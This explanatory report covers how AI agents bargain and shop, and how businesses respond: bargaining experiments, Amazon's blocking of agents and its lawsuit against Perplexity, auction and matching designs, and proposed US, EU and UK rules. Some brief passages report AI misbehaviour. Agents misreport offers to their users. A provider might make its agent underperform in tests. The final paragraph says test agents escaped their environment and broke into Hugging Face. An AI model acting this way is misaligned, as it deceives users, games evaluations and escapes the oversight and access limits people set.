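People may penalize an agent just because they know it is an AI. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested this with 2,234 people in the United States. In each of ten rounds, groups of three divided 12 points. Any two players could agree on a division and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. Each point was worth about 25 pence at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes. One randomly chosen round determined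 each player's bonus.

Players saw each opponent labelled as human or AI, but every opponent was human. Players didn't know their own label. Because the researchers assigned labels without regard to ability, differences in earnings mainly show how people responded to the labels. In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less.

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
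| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings in those rounds | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Players labelled AI earned less mainly because they received smaller shares when they were included, which cost them about 11 pence a round, or 71% of the gap. Being left out more often cost them about 4 pence, or 29%. Counting only how often people reach a deal could therefore miss most of the disadvantage of being labelled AI. By contrast, an earlier experiment with the same kind of game found that women earned less than men mostly because others left them out.

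The difference appeared in players' opening offers. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered the human 3.33 points on average and the supposed AI 2.39. Players labelled AI, who didn't know about their own label, made a similar distinction (3.23 against 2.58). They also earned less when all three players agreed to the deal, and the gap did not clearly narrow over the ten rounds.

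The penalty was 22 pence a round when one of the three players was labelled AI, and 12 pence when two were. But the label mostly moved money between players. Groups with one AI label earned an average total of about £2.42 a round, almost exactly the same as groups with none. Groups with three earned slightly less, about £2.30.

The researchers told half the groups that the AI players acted independently and the other half that the AI players might be acting for people who had delegated their decisions. If people treated AI players worse because they thought no human would lose by it, the second description should have narrowed the gap. The gap was 16.0 pence with independent AI players and 14.8 pence with possible delegates, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the test narrowly failed to rule out a reduction of about 7 pence (*p* = 0.051), so delegation might still reduce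 the gap by almost half.

Godazgar and colleagues can't tell whether players thought an AI deserved less or expected it to accept less. Only the second explanation would give people a reason to make better offers to a tough agent after it had rejected a few bad ones. Real agents may also bargain differently from these players, who could communicate only through their proposals. About 9% of the participants who answered a question about whether the AI players were really AI said they had doubted it.

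Other experiments have had mixed results. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, studied 3,552 people and found less fairness, trust and cooperation in two-player games when a language model was involved. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but were more willing to give up money when a person would receive the algorithm's earnings. This suggests people care who is behind an agent, at least when the game makes that clear. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) also reports mixed evidence on whether people respond to AI negotiators as they do to human ones.

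### Negotiators who believe their opponent has AI help

*Examining the Role of Gender in Reactions to AI-Augmentation in Negotiation* (Bahmani, 2026) is closer to the question of unequal agents. Participants negotiated a three-part business deal worth up to 160 points to them. Some were told that their opponent had trained with AI negotiation bots and might also have an AI coach. This was untrue, so any effect came from what participants believed.

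The information had no clear overall effect on their results, but women and men responded differently.

| Average points | Not told about AI help | Told about AI help | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, 115 students in total | 112.2 | 94.4 | 0.047 |
| Men, same experiment | 105.2 | 108.6 | 0.54 |
| Women, 290 working adults in total | 90.6 | 83.9 | 0.072 |
| Men, same experiment | 86.8 | 93.1 | 0.097 |

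The students negotiated with each other by video, while the working adults negotiated by text with an AI system they were meant to believe was a person. The difference between men's and women's responses was statistically significant in both experiments, although the dissertation gives two different *p*-values for the second (0.006 and 0.015). The large drop among female students is less reliable than it looks because the reported margins of error imply only about 16 women in each group.

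Bahmani expected that being told the opponent had AI help would make women worry about confirming a stereotype and make men feel their masculinity was threatened, but neither feeling explained the results. Among the students, women opened with lower demands when they believed the opponent had AI help, while men opened with higher ones. This difference was not significant among the working adults.

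Telling the working adults about the AI help didn't significantly change how they rated their outcome, the process, the relationship or their feelings about themselves. People may therefore bargain differently against an opponent with an advantage without feeling worse about the negotiation. The materials presented AI help as an increasingly normal professional practice, which may have made it seem more acceptable.

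There is still no direct evidence on how people react to unequal agents. Bahmani's participants had no agent of their own, and the players in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment made every decision themselves. Niszczota and Grützner's workers weren't competing with the people who punished them. Project Deal gave people unequal agents, but Anthropic told them about the difference only after they had rated their deals. A direct test would give the two people in each pair agents of different quality, tell some pairs about the difference, and let everyone turn down the result. More refusals among the informed pairs would show that people will give up money over unequal agents.

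### Fair offers and taking turns

People also bring to negotiations habits of fairness that agents may not share. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and purpose-built programs in a chip-trading game much like the one described earlier. People tended to propose trades that looked fair, although their pay depended only on their own gains. The purpose-built programs proposed trades that strongly favoured themselves, and other players often rejected these trades.

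The groups of self-interested programs still achieved the most, 74% to 80% of the possible gain. Groups of people achieved 59% in the version with three colours of chips. A group can therefore achieve a large total gain without fair offers. But each program played only with copies of itself, which accepted any trade that seemed to benefit them. People might have refused some of those trades because they looked unfair.

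Fairness can also help people avoid a costly contest. In *Descriptions of artificial opponents shape human competitive behaviour* (2026), people competed for a prize over 30 rounds against either another person or one of two AI agents. Pairs of people sometimes tacitly took turns winning at a low price, but this seldom happened with an agent. Both players came out ahead in 14.9% of the human pairs but only 5.1% of the pairs with an agent, even though the typical price was lower against an agent. The researchers attribute the effect to the particular agents they built, so a developer could presumably build one that takes turns.

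## How businesses block or redirect their customers' agents

An online store can block its customers' agents altogether. Amazon began blocking Meta's AI agent, Muse, on the evening of 20 September 2026, twelve days after its launch. Customers who had sent Muse to shop there saw a pop-up warning that an unauthorised AI agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, but Meta declined.

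### Why a store may not want agents

Advertising is an obvious reason to block agents. A person who searches Amazon sees sponsored products among the ordinary results, and sellers pay for those places because shoppers look at them. Someone who sends an agent sees only the few products it selected. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that Amazon could lose tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue this way. The store also loses control over which products a customer notices first. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works at Amazon, expect page designs that favour the store to influence agents much less than they influence people.

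Suppose a store earns $4 on each sale and another $3 from the advertisements a person sees while shopping. When an agent buys, the store earns only the $4. If it blocks 100 agents, it gives up $400 and earns $7 from each owner who comes back to shop themselves, so blocking is profitable if at least 58 of them do. A store with a huge range and fast delivery is more likely to get that many back than a small shop with many close rivals, so blocking may be most attractive to the stores that are hardest for customers to avoid.

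Some objections would apply even to a store without advertising. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see the passwords it uses. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without considering their shopping history. Agents can load far more pages than a person would, and the site pays for the traffic. If an agent orders the wrong thing, the customer will probably expect the store to fix the mistake.

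Outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason matters to Amazon, but better technology could deal with some of them. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association for secure logins, is working with Google and Mastercard on standards for verifying payments by agents, as LaMontagne reports in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*. If a store still refused agents that identified themselves and met such a standard, security would be a less convincing reason.

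### Blocks, fees and prices that are hard to compare

The mildest way to refuse an agent is to list it in robots.txt, a file that names the automated visitors a website doesn't want. In November 2025, Amazon added two OpenAI programs to its list, including the one that fetches live information when someone asks ChatGPT a question. According to a paper by OpenAI's researchers, cited by Modern Retail (2025), these programs help answer about 50 million shopping questions a day. Amazon had already taken steps against crawlers from Meta, Google and Perplexity. The file isn't legally binding, as EMARKETER points out in *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*, so it stops only programs whose developers choose to respect it.

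A site can enforce a refusal only if it recognises the agent. Browsers send every site a line of text called a user-agent string, which names the software requesting the page. An agent can identify itself there, but the site can then block it or, in principle, show it different prices. People labelled as AI earned less in the bargaining experiment described earlier, and an agent that identifies itself to a store could likewise get a worse deal.

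A site can also charge agents for access. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, offers a feature for this called pay-per-crawl. Shahidi and colleagues see a sound economic reason for such fees, because each visit costs the site money and an agent that pays nothing has little reason to limit its visits. Suppose a page costs a tenth of a cent to serve and an agent opens 500 pages to find a kettle. The search costs the shops 50 cents, and charging the agent that amount would discourage searches worth less than that to the customer.

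A higher fee could bring back the search costs that agents were supposed to remove. If every shop charged an agent $2 to see its prices, the fee would discourage looking elsewhere, as the customer's time did in Diamond's kettle example. Each shop's fee mainly protects its rivals, by discouraging their customers from checking that shop's prices, so shops would gain most if they all charged one.

Other sellers may let agents in but make their offers harder to compare. For example, each shop could bundle the same kettle with different accessories. Agents can find fees that first appear at checkout, but only if the store lets them log in and get that far.

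Different customers may also see different prices. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) describes a test in which 437 volunteers shopped for the same groceries through the delivery company Instacart. At one supermarket in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Instacart said that it had varied prices at random without using personal data, and it ended its price tests within two weeks after the findings were published in December 2025. The volunteers were people, but an agent checking the price for one customer would also see only one of the four prices. A provider with millions of agents could compare the prices they see much more effectively than a small provider could.

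Even when businesses use no tricks, easier search can make prices higher and more varied if products differ, according to research cited by Shahidi and colleagues. Suppose an agent discovers that its user would pay $15 extra for a quiet kettle, and only one company makes one. That company can charge almost $15 more than its rivals and still make the sale, so it keeps most of the benefit of the user finding a better kettle.

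Sellers can also try to influence what agents choose. Companies have begun to adapt their web pages for language models, as they have long done for search engines. An agent may ignore a flattering advertisement but still give too much weight to a product description written for a language model. Shahidi and colleagues think sellers are likely to respond to agents this way, but they don't measure how often it changes a purchase.

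### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main court case about such refusals concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional assistant that can find products on Amazon and order them from the customer's account. SiliconANGLE reported that about a year before the lawsuit, Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using agents on its site, and that Perplexity agreed but started again with Comet. Amazon also warned Perplexity before Comet's release that it wouldn't authorise the assistant. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025, after technical blocks and a formal demand to stop had failed.

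Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the federal act, it had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. On 9 March 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred Perplexity's agents from protected areas of the store while the case continued (Law360, *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com*, 2026). She found the question close but thought Amazon was likely to win. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it on or shortly before 17 March, the date of Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay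 on Amazon for Now* (2026).

Perplexity argued that its computers never entered Amazon's and that the assistant did only what the user told it to. It compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details at checkout. Outside court, Perplexity has also argued that an agent has the same permissions as its user and that Amazon mainly wants to keep showing people advertisements. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers direct what the assistant does inside a customer's account. It also said that the assistant does much more than display web pages, and that Perplexity itself had described it as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

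On 4 August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges vacated the injunction against Perplexity. Their decision depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges therefore concluded that "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers". They said the assistant could not be the one gaining access, because the law applies to people and companies and the assistant is a tool, however advanced.

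The hacking law also carries criminal penalties, so the judges resolved any doubt about its meaning against liability. They were concerned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Judge Milan Smith also wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

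The decision doesn't oblige Amazon to admit agents. The judges ruled only on access under these two laws and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways. They added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, therefore warns that Perplexity may still face other claims. In comments on the same article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, recalls that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers grab scarce tickets. Amazon might likewise win on other grounds. Goldman also asks whether Amazon could now sue the users, since the court decided that they are the ones who access the site.

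Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Constantin reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from its own servers. That could matter a good deal, because the judges based their decision on a particular account of how Comet works. The case was still open in early November, and no court had made a final decision on whether Perplexity may send its assistant to Amazon.

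### What the ruling may mean for Muse and Dots

Unlike Comet, Muse and Dots browse from computers in the cloud, so their providers' systems may contact a store directly. WSGR Data Advisor advises companies to avoid such direct connections. A court could still decide that the customer, rather than the provider, is the one gaining access. Goldman mentions an earlier copyright case in which the court treated customers of a remote television recording service as the ones making the copies because they pressed the button. But that case concerned a different law, and a personal agent makes many more decisions than a video recorder.

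Amazon compares Muse to food delivery apps and says such services should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a personal agent that uses one customer's account is more like an assistant sent out with a shopping list, and few people would expect the assistant to ask the shop for permission. But one company runs all the Muse agents and stores their users' passwords, so a mistake in its software could affect many orders at once. That gives a store a better reason to want some say over the agents.

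### The customer's agent and the store's agent

A store that blocks its customers' agents can offer its own agent instead. In May 2026, Amazon introduced Alexa for Shopping, which answers some searches with AI-written comparisons and suggestions. It replaced Rufus, an assistant that customers had to open by clicking an icon. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reported that the new assistant would appear in the search bar by default.

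Shahidi and colleagues call a customer's own agent a "bring-your-own" agent and one the store supplies a "bowling-shoe" agent, after the shoes that bowling alleys rent out.

| | Agent the customer brings | Agent the store supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Muse or a Dot | Alexa for Shopping |
| Whom it serves | The customer, unless its provider has conflicting interests | The customer, as far as this suits the store |
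| What it can see | The customer's preferences across many sites, but only the store data it can get access to | The store's own data and tools, but less about what the customer does elsewhere |
| Where it can shop | Any store that admits it | Mainly the store that runs it |
| Cost to the customer | Some setting up and perhaps a subscription | Almost no effort |

The store's agent may give better advice about the store's own products. For example, the store's return records might show that a certain kettle often leaks, so its agent recommends another at the same price that is worth $10 more to the customer. The customer's own agent might miss the defect but find the leaky kettle for $8 less elsewhere. The customer would then be $2 better off with the store's agent. If the other shop were $15 cheaper, they would be $5 better off with their own.

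A customer who uses only the store's agent can't make this comparison. LaMontagne points out that such an agent may never mention a competitor's product, and that most users will probably find it helpful without realising how limited its choices are. A store also has less reason to keep its prices low if its customers rarely see those of other stores.

The two kinds of agent could also work together. Shahidi and colleagues imagine a customer's agent asking Walmart's agent for help, which would combine knowledge of the customer with knowledge of the store. The Personal Agent Protocol, which Meta is developing with Shopify and Walmart, could make this possible for Muse users. But the store's agent would decide what to disclose, and customers would find it harder to check a conversation between two agents than a web page.

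### When access depends on contracts

Amazon has refused Muse, while Meta has worked with Walmart, which suggests that two equally capable agents may soon have quite different choices of shops. Sharp and colleagues count the tools and data an agent can use as part of its quality. That access depends on the provider's agreements with other companies, and a better model or better instructions can't make up for a lack of it.

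Suppose a kettle costs $50 at a store that admits only one of two agents and $58 at the next cheapest shop. People with the excluded agent pay $8 more, even if their agent searches perfectly everywhere else. They could check the store themselves, but that takes the time the agent was supposed to save. People who work long hours or find websites hard to use would lose more from the block than people who enjoy shopping around.

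Large providers will probably get better terms from stores, because they can offer them millions of customers. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* describes how a partnership between the two companies could combine their customer profiles. A small developer, or someone running an open model on their own computer, has much less to offer. If stores charge for access, providers might also limit the most expensive stores to paying subscribers. Agents on free plans would then search fewer stores, even if they used the same model as agents on paid plans.

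Such agreements can still make agents better. Forrester notes that OpenAI's Instant Checkout didn't show whether products were in stock, while Amazon keeps detailed inventory data. An agent with access to that data would waste less of its principal's time on sold-out products. But the agreement could also oblige the agent to favour the store's products, which would add to providers' existing conflicts of interest.

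Shahidi told LaMontagne that consumers could all end up using stores' agents or all bringing their own, depending on what access companies grant and regulators protect. He expects the result to be hard to reverse once companies have set their defaults. Meanwhile, providers could make differences in access easier to notice by having agents list the stores they couldn't check. A customer who knew the search had left out Amazon could at least decide whether to look there themselves.

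## Rules and market designs that change the outcome

An agent that lists the stores it couldn't check warns its user, who still has to check them. Some stronger remedies change the procedure in which agents compete, so that having a better agent is less of an advantage or a flood of requests does less harm. Others change which agents people have, whom those agents must serve, and where they may operate.

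### Auctions in which honesty is the best strategy

A procedure is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. One example is the second-price auction. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The table shows what someone who values a bicycle at $70 would gain from three possible bids.

| Highest bid from anyone else | Bids $60 | Bids $70 | Bids $80 |
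|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| $65 | $0 (loses) | $5 | $5 |
| $75 | $0 (loses) | $0 (loses) | −$5 |
| $90 | $0 (loses) | $0 (loses) | $0 (loses) |

Bidding $70, the bicycle's true value to the bidder, is never worse than bidding another amount. The bidder's own bid decides only whether they win, while the other bids decide the price. A bid of $60 therefore saves nothing if it wins, and it can lose a bicycle that was available for $65. A bid of $80 changes the result only when the bidder would have to pay more than $70. A simple agent that bids its user's true value therefore does as well as the most sophisticated one.

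In an auction where winners pay their own bid, the quality of the agent matters again. Suppose the item is worth $70 to the user and the highest other bid is $50. An agent that predicts this can bid $51 and gain $19, while one that guesses badly and bids $65 gains $5.

Sellers don't necessarily lose money by switching to second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100, the seller gets $33.33 on average whether the winner pays the second-highest bid or their own, because bidders who pay their own bid offer less than the item is worth to them. But bidders in a second-price auction have to trust whoever runs it. A dishonest seller who saw a top bid of $70 could add a fake bid of $69 to raise the price. Agents could also cheat the seller by agreeing not to bid against each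 other.

Auctions need several bidders. When there is only one buyer and one seller, and neither knows the other's valuation, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies that no voluntary, strategy-proof procedure can generally guarantee every mutually beneficial trade without an outside subsidy. For example, a fixed price of $55 is strategy-proof, but a seller who needs at least $60 will reject it even if the buyer would have paid $70.

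### How Boston changed its school admissions

In *Leveling the Playing Field* (2008), Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez analysed a procedure that Boston's public schools used until 2005. Families ranked the schools they wanted. Each school first admitted children who had ranked it first, in order of priority (for living nearby, for example), and these places were final. It then considered children who had ranked it second.

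Suppose three schools have one place each, and Clara, Dev and Eva all prefer North to Park and Park to South. Eva has the highest priority at North. Clara has the highest at Park, followed by Dev. If all three families rank the schools honestly, Eva gets North, Clara gets Park and Dev gets South. But if Dev's parents realize he has no chance at North and rank Park first, Park admits him in the first round, and Clara ends up at South despite her higher priority at Park.

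Pathak and Sönmez proved that this happens more generally. In equilibrium, honest families in effect lose their priority to strategic ones at every school except their first choice. In the equilibrium that is best for them, strategic families do at least as well under this procedure as under a strategy-proof one, so they have reason to defend it. The result is theoretical and doesn't measure how many children in Boston lost a place this way.

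Boston replaced the procedure with deferred acceptance, in which schools admit children only provisionally until the end. Park would hold its place for Dev at first, but after North rejected Clara, she would apply to Park and displace him, so his parents would gain nothing by putting Park first.

Under the old procedure, a capable agent could study past admissions and tell parents when to misreport their preferences. If every family had one, Clara's agent would have put Park first too, and she would have got her place. Deferred acceptance achieves the same result without any family needing such an agent.

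Shahidi and colleagues think agents could bring deferred acceptance to job markets and other places that rarely use it today. The procedure needs a full ranking of the options, which is hard for a person facing hundreds of vacancies, but an agent could produce one from a description of what the person wants. Deferred acceptance guarantees that participants can't gain by misreporting their preferences only on the side that makes the proposals. If applicants propose, employers may still gain by misreporting theirs.

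### Budgets and unclear wishes

Strategy-proof procedures don't remove the advantages of money. Someone who values the bicycle at $70 but has only $40 will lose the auction to someone who values it at $50. Clara got her place because she lives near Park, and homes near good schools tend to cost more.

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between people who can't fully describe their preferences to an agent and agents that misunderstand the description. Both problems should be worse for someone buying a home than for someone selling one. A seller mostly has to weigh price against speed, while a buyer may care about the commute, schools, layout, light and much else, and small errors can add up to the wrong house. Machine fluency therefore still matters in a strategy-proof procedure, but only for conveying preferences, not for outwitting others.

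### Fees, deposits and caps

Crowding occurs because people don't pay for the trouble their requests cause others. In the restaurant example, a diner's spare tables cost other diners $8. Charging an $8 fee for them would stop diners from booking sp 

tables unless they value the flexibility at more than $8. The restaurants could use the money to lower their prices. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to introduce similar charges for posts and listings once agents can produce them in bulk.

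A flat fee takes a larger share of a poorer person's income. If a job application costs $2, someone who sends 50 in a month pays $100, which is 5% of a monthly income of $2,000 but only 1% of $10,000. An applicant who is short of money may also drop a serious application while a wealthier one sends several on a whim, so employers can't tell from the payment alone who is most interested.

A free allowance would avoid much of this. If everyone could send 50 applications a month for free and paid only for more, the fee would fall mainly on mass applicants. A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, takes this approach to web traffic. Its June 2026 draft lets large platforms charge an agent's provider, or limit the agent's use, once the agent exceeds a reasonable number of requests, for example by checking a price thousands of times an hour (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*,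 2026).

The effect of the limit depends largely on where a platform sets it. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. If a person would open 10 pages to find a kettle, the agent might open 200, so an allowance based on human shoppers would make an agent's ordinary searches expensive.

Refundable deposits cost people nothing if they keep their reservations. A diner who puts down $20 at each of three restaurants for the same evening loses $40, because they can turn up at only one. But deposits are harder on people who can't spare $20 for a week, or whose child falls ill on the day. Restaurants could instead ban people from booking for a month if they don't turn up, which would penalise rich and poor diners more equally.

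Per-person caps deal directly with unequal numbers of agents. If each renter may request five viewings a week, someone with 100 agents can request no more viewings than someone with one. A cap can also prevent wasteful spending. In an even Tullock contest, limiting each side to $5 instead of $25 would leave the odds unchanged and save $40 in total.

Limits on requests per person are hard to enforce because platforms can't easily tell whether each account belongs to a different person. Someone with 20 accounts can make 100 requests under a limit of five per account, and Shahidi and colleagues point out that a banned user can simply open another account. The World Foundation proposes scanning people's irises to confirm that each is a unique human. This would work well only if most people joined, and they would have to provide biometric data even for tasks as minor as booking a table.

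### Lotteries and laws against bots

A lottery removes the advantage of speed. If 1,000 fans can enter a draw for 100 tickets at any time during a week, each has a 10% chance, and reloading the page 50 times a second doesn't help. Fake accounts remain a problem, because someone who enters ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one ticket. Easy entry can also attract more people, and if agents enter 4,000 more who are only mildly interested, everyone's chance falls to 2%. Charging winners automatically would discourage such entries.

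Lotteries don't account for how much people want the tickets, and winners may sell them to fans willing to pay more. The organiser can put names on the tickets to prevent this, but then someone who falls ill can't pass a ticket on to a friend.

Random assignment can also reduce crowding among agents that tend to make the same choices. In the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, giving each agent a different random number helped some models much more than others. A booking system that assigned places at random wouldn't depend on how the agents used their numbers.

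The United States has had a law against ticket bots, the BOTS Act, since December 2016. It forbids getting around the technical measures that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits and queues. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought its first cases under the law in January 2021. The law doesn't forbid automation itself, so a personal agent that waited in the queue and bought two tickets would probably be legal, while one that opened 50 sessions to evade the queue would not. The law covers only event tickets, so it doesn't apply to restaurant reservations or apartment rentals.

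### A baseline agent for everyone

Fees and lotteries change how agents compete but don't help people who have no agent or whose agent makes costly mistakes. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that every citizen should be entitled to a certain level of help from AI agents. A government could run a public agent or subsidise private ones. A $20 monthly plan for 10 million people would cost the government $2.4 billion a year.

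Evidence from bargaining suggests that a baseline agent wouldn't have to be among the best to prevent most loss-making deals. In Liang and Xu's study of supply contracts, moving from the weakest tier of models to the middle one almost eliminated such deals and recovered more than twice as much surplus as moving from the middle tier to the best. A baseline agent would do less to protect its user's share of the surplus, because the other side could still have a better agent.

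A government could help everyone get a personal agent by backing a single provider or by offering subsidies, but both approaches have drawbacks. Sharp and colleagues warn that a government that backs a single provider could become dependent on it and weaken competition. Subsidies preserve choice, but providers may capture some of the money by raising prices. A state-run agent would also have to challenge the state when necessary, for instance when an office wrongly refuses someone a benefit.

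Governments could instead limit how capable the best agents may be. This would narrow the gap between those agents and the rest, but Sharp and colleagues think it could hold back innovation. They add that heavy requirements might lead companies to withdraw from small countries, which would leave people there with no agent.

### Matching agents of similar ability

A marketplace could also make bargaining more even by having both sides use the same model, or by pairing agents of similar strength. Mismatched agents shifted prices in the experiments described earlier, but a stronger model's advantages should largely cancel out when both sides have it.

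Pairing agents of similar strength works better for games than for trade, because a chess player can play any opponent of similar strength but a tenant has to deal with whoever owns the apartment. Suppose a bicycle's owner has a weak agent and would accept as little as $40. The only buyer with an equally weak agent would pay up to $45, while a buyer with a strong agent would pay up to $70. Even if the strong agent took 80% of the $30 surplus, the seller would gain $6, compared with at most $5 from the other buyer. Keeping weak agents away from strong ones could therefore hurt the people with weak agents, whom the rule is meant to protect.

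Offering both sides the same model avoids this problem. For example, a rental site could lend the tenant an agent as good as the landlord's. But the tenant would have to trust that a site paid by landlords had supplied a loyal agent. People would also still have different alternatives and give their agents different instructions, and instructions mattered a great deal in the Camry experiment.

Ability is also hard to measure. An agent that buys well may sell badly, so a marketplace would need separate ratings for each role and perhaps each kind of product. A provider could have its agent perform badly in tests to get easier opponents.

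### A legal duty of loyalty

Lawyers and trustees owe a duty of loyalty to the people they act for, and lawmakers could extend it to agents. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. According to Warner's office, the bill's June draft would bar an agent from benefiting itself at the user's expense or acting against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. The agent would also have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records that the user can see. Users couldn't waive these duties, so a provider couldn't remove them in its terms of service.

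The draft allows commissions as long as the agent doesn't put them ahead of its user's interests. In the television example, the provider could earn a commission on the set that was best for its user, but couldn't recommend the worse one to earn a commission.

Proving a breach would be difficult, since agents sometimes steer wealthy users towards expensive options even when they earn no commission. Records would help prove other faults, such as misreporting the other side's offers to the user, which some agents did in the experiment by Pan, Lyu and colleagues. Most users won't read them, so enforcing the duty would depend on regulators and auditors who do. The draft counts each affected user as a separate violation, so the FTC could punish a provider that takes a little from each of millions of people.

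The duty could make free agents harder to finance. The bill would stop providers from using people's data for advertising or profiling, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects this to push providers towards subscriptions. People who can't afford a subscription might then lose a biased but useful agent and have no replacement, unless someone paid for a baseline agent.

Loyalty also doesn't help people outside the deal. A perfectly loyal agent would still book spare tables and keep its owner's dollar out of the road fund. A strict duty of loyalty might even make it risky for a provider to design agents that hold back for others' sake, because the draft's instruction to avoid harm covers only harm to the user.

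The bill also leaves open who pays for honest mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The bill doesn't divide such losses between the user, the hotel, the platform and the provider, so a bank can still make the customer pay, as Wells Fargo has done.

### European and British rules

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation it proposed on 11 November, would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. It includes rules for automated systems that make contracts for consumers. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, explains that users would have to choose one of three settings the first time they used such a system:

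- They approve every contract.
- They approve only certain kinds, such as purchases above a price they set.
- They let the agent make contracts alone.

Users could change the setting at any time. Before asking for approval, an agent would have to state the price and identify the seller. The proposal also includes a duty to inform consumers, meant to prevent "double agents" that secretly serve someone else. These rules would give people more control over a purchase, but a person who sees the price and the seller still doesn't see the offers the agent rejected.

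The proposal would ban prices based on a customer's profile only when the pricing is likely to cause harm and the trader is reasonably certain that the customer is a minor or vulnerable, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Traders wouldn't have to collect extra data to check a customer's age or vulnerability. A seller could therefore still charge an ordinary customer more after learning that they were in a hurry.

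The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments had taken a position by mid-November.

Britain already regulates AI agents under general laws that were not written for them. Its Competition and Markets Authority says in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that an agent that steers or misleads consumers in a way that harms their economic interests is likely to be unlawful. Businesses remain responsible whether a person or an AI system deals with the customer.

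### Open access to stores and platforms

A loyal agent is of limited use if the main stores refuse it. The AI AGENT Act would require large platforms to admit registered agents "on the same terms as a user" and to give outside agents access equivalent to what their own agents get. According to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, the June draft covered social media, online shopping, personal finance and AI services with more than 50 million monthly American users.

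Platforms could still refuse an agent for privacy or security reasons. The draft would make them publish their standards and report each refusal to the FTC. The agent's provider would have about 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal. Amazon could keep out an agent for storing passwords carelessly, but not simply for showing people fewer advertisements.

Pattison and colleagues similarly argue that anyone entitled to use a website should normally be able to use it through an agent, much as they can choose their own browser. In their view, restrictions should address a concrete risk and go no further than necessary. They doubt that lost advertising income justifies a restriction, since the law already lets people use ad blockers.

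The comparison with ad blockers doesn't show who would pay for the change. A store that loses advertising income may raise its prices, and people who shop without an agent would pay them too. Rothschild expects an open marketplace to spread the gains more evenly than closed platforms do, but nobody has measured this.

Security is a stronger objection. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to an investigation by the research group METR, cited by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm notes that compulsory access could give attackers more ways in. To limit this risk, the bill provides a separate entrance for registered agents, where platforms can check them and withdraw their access.

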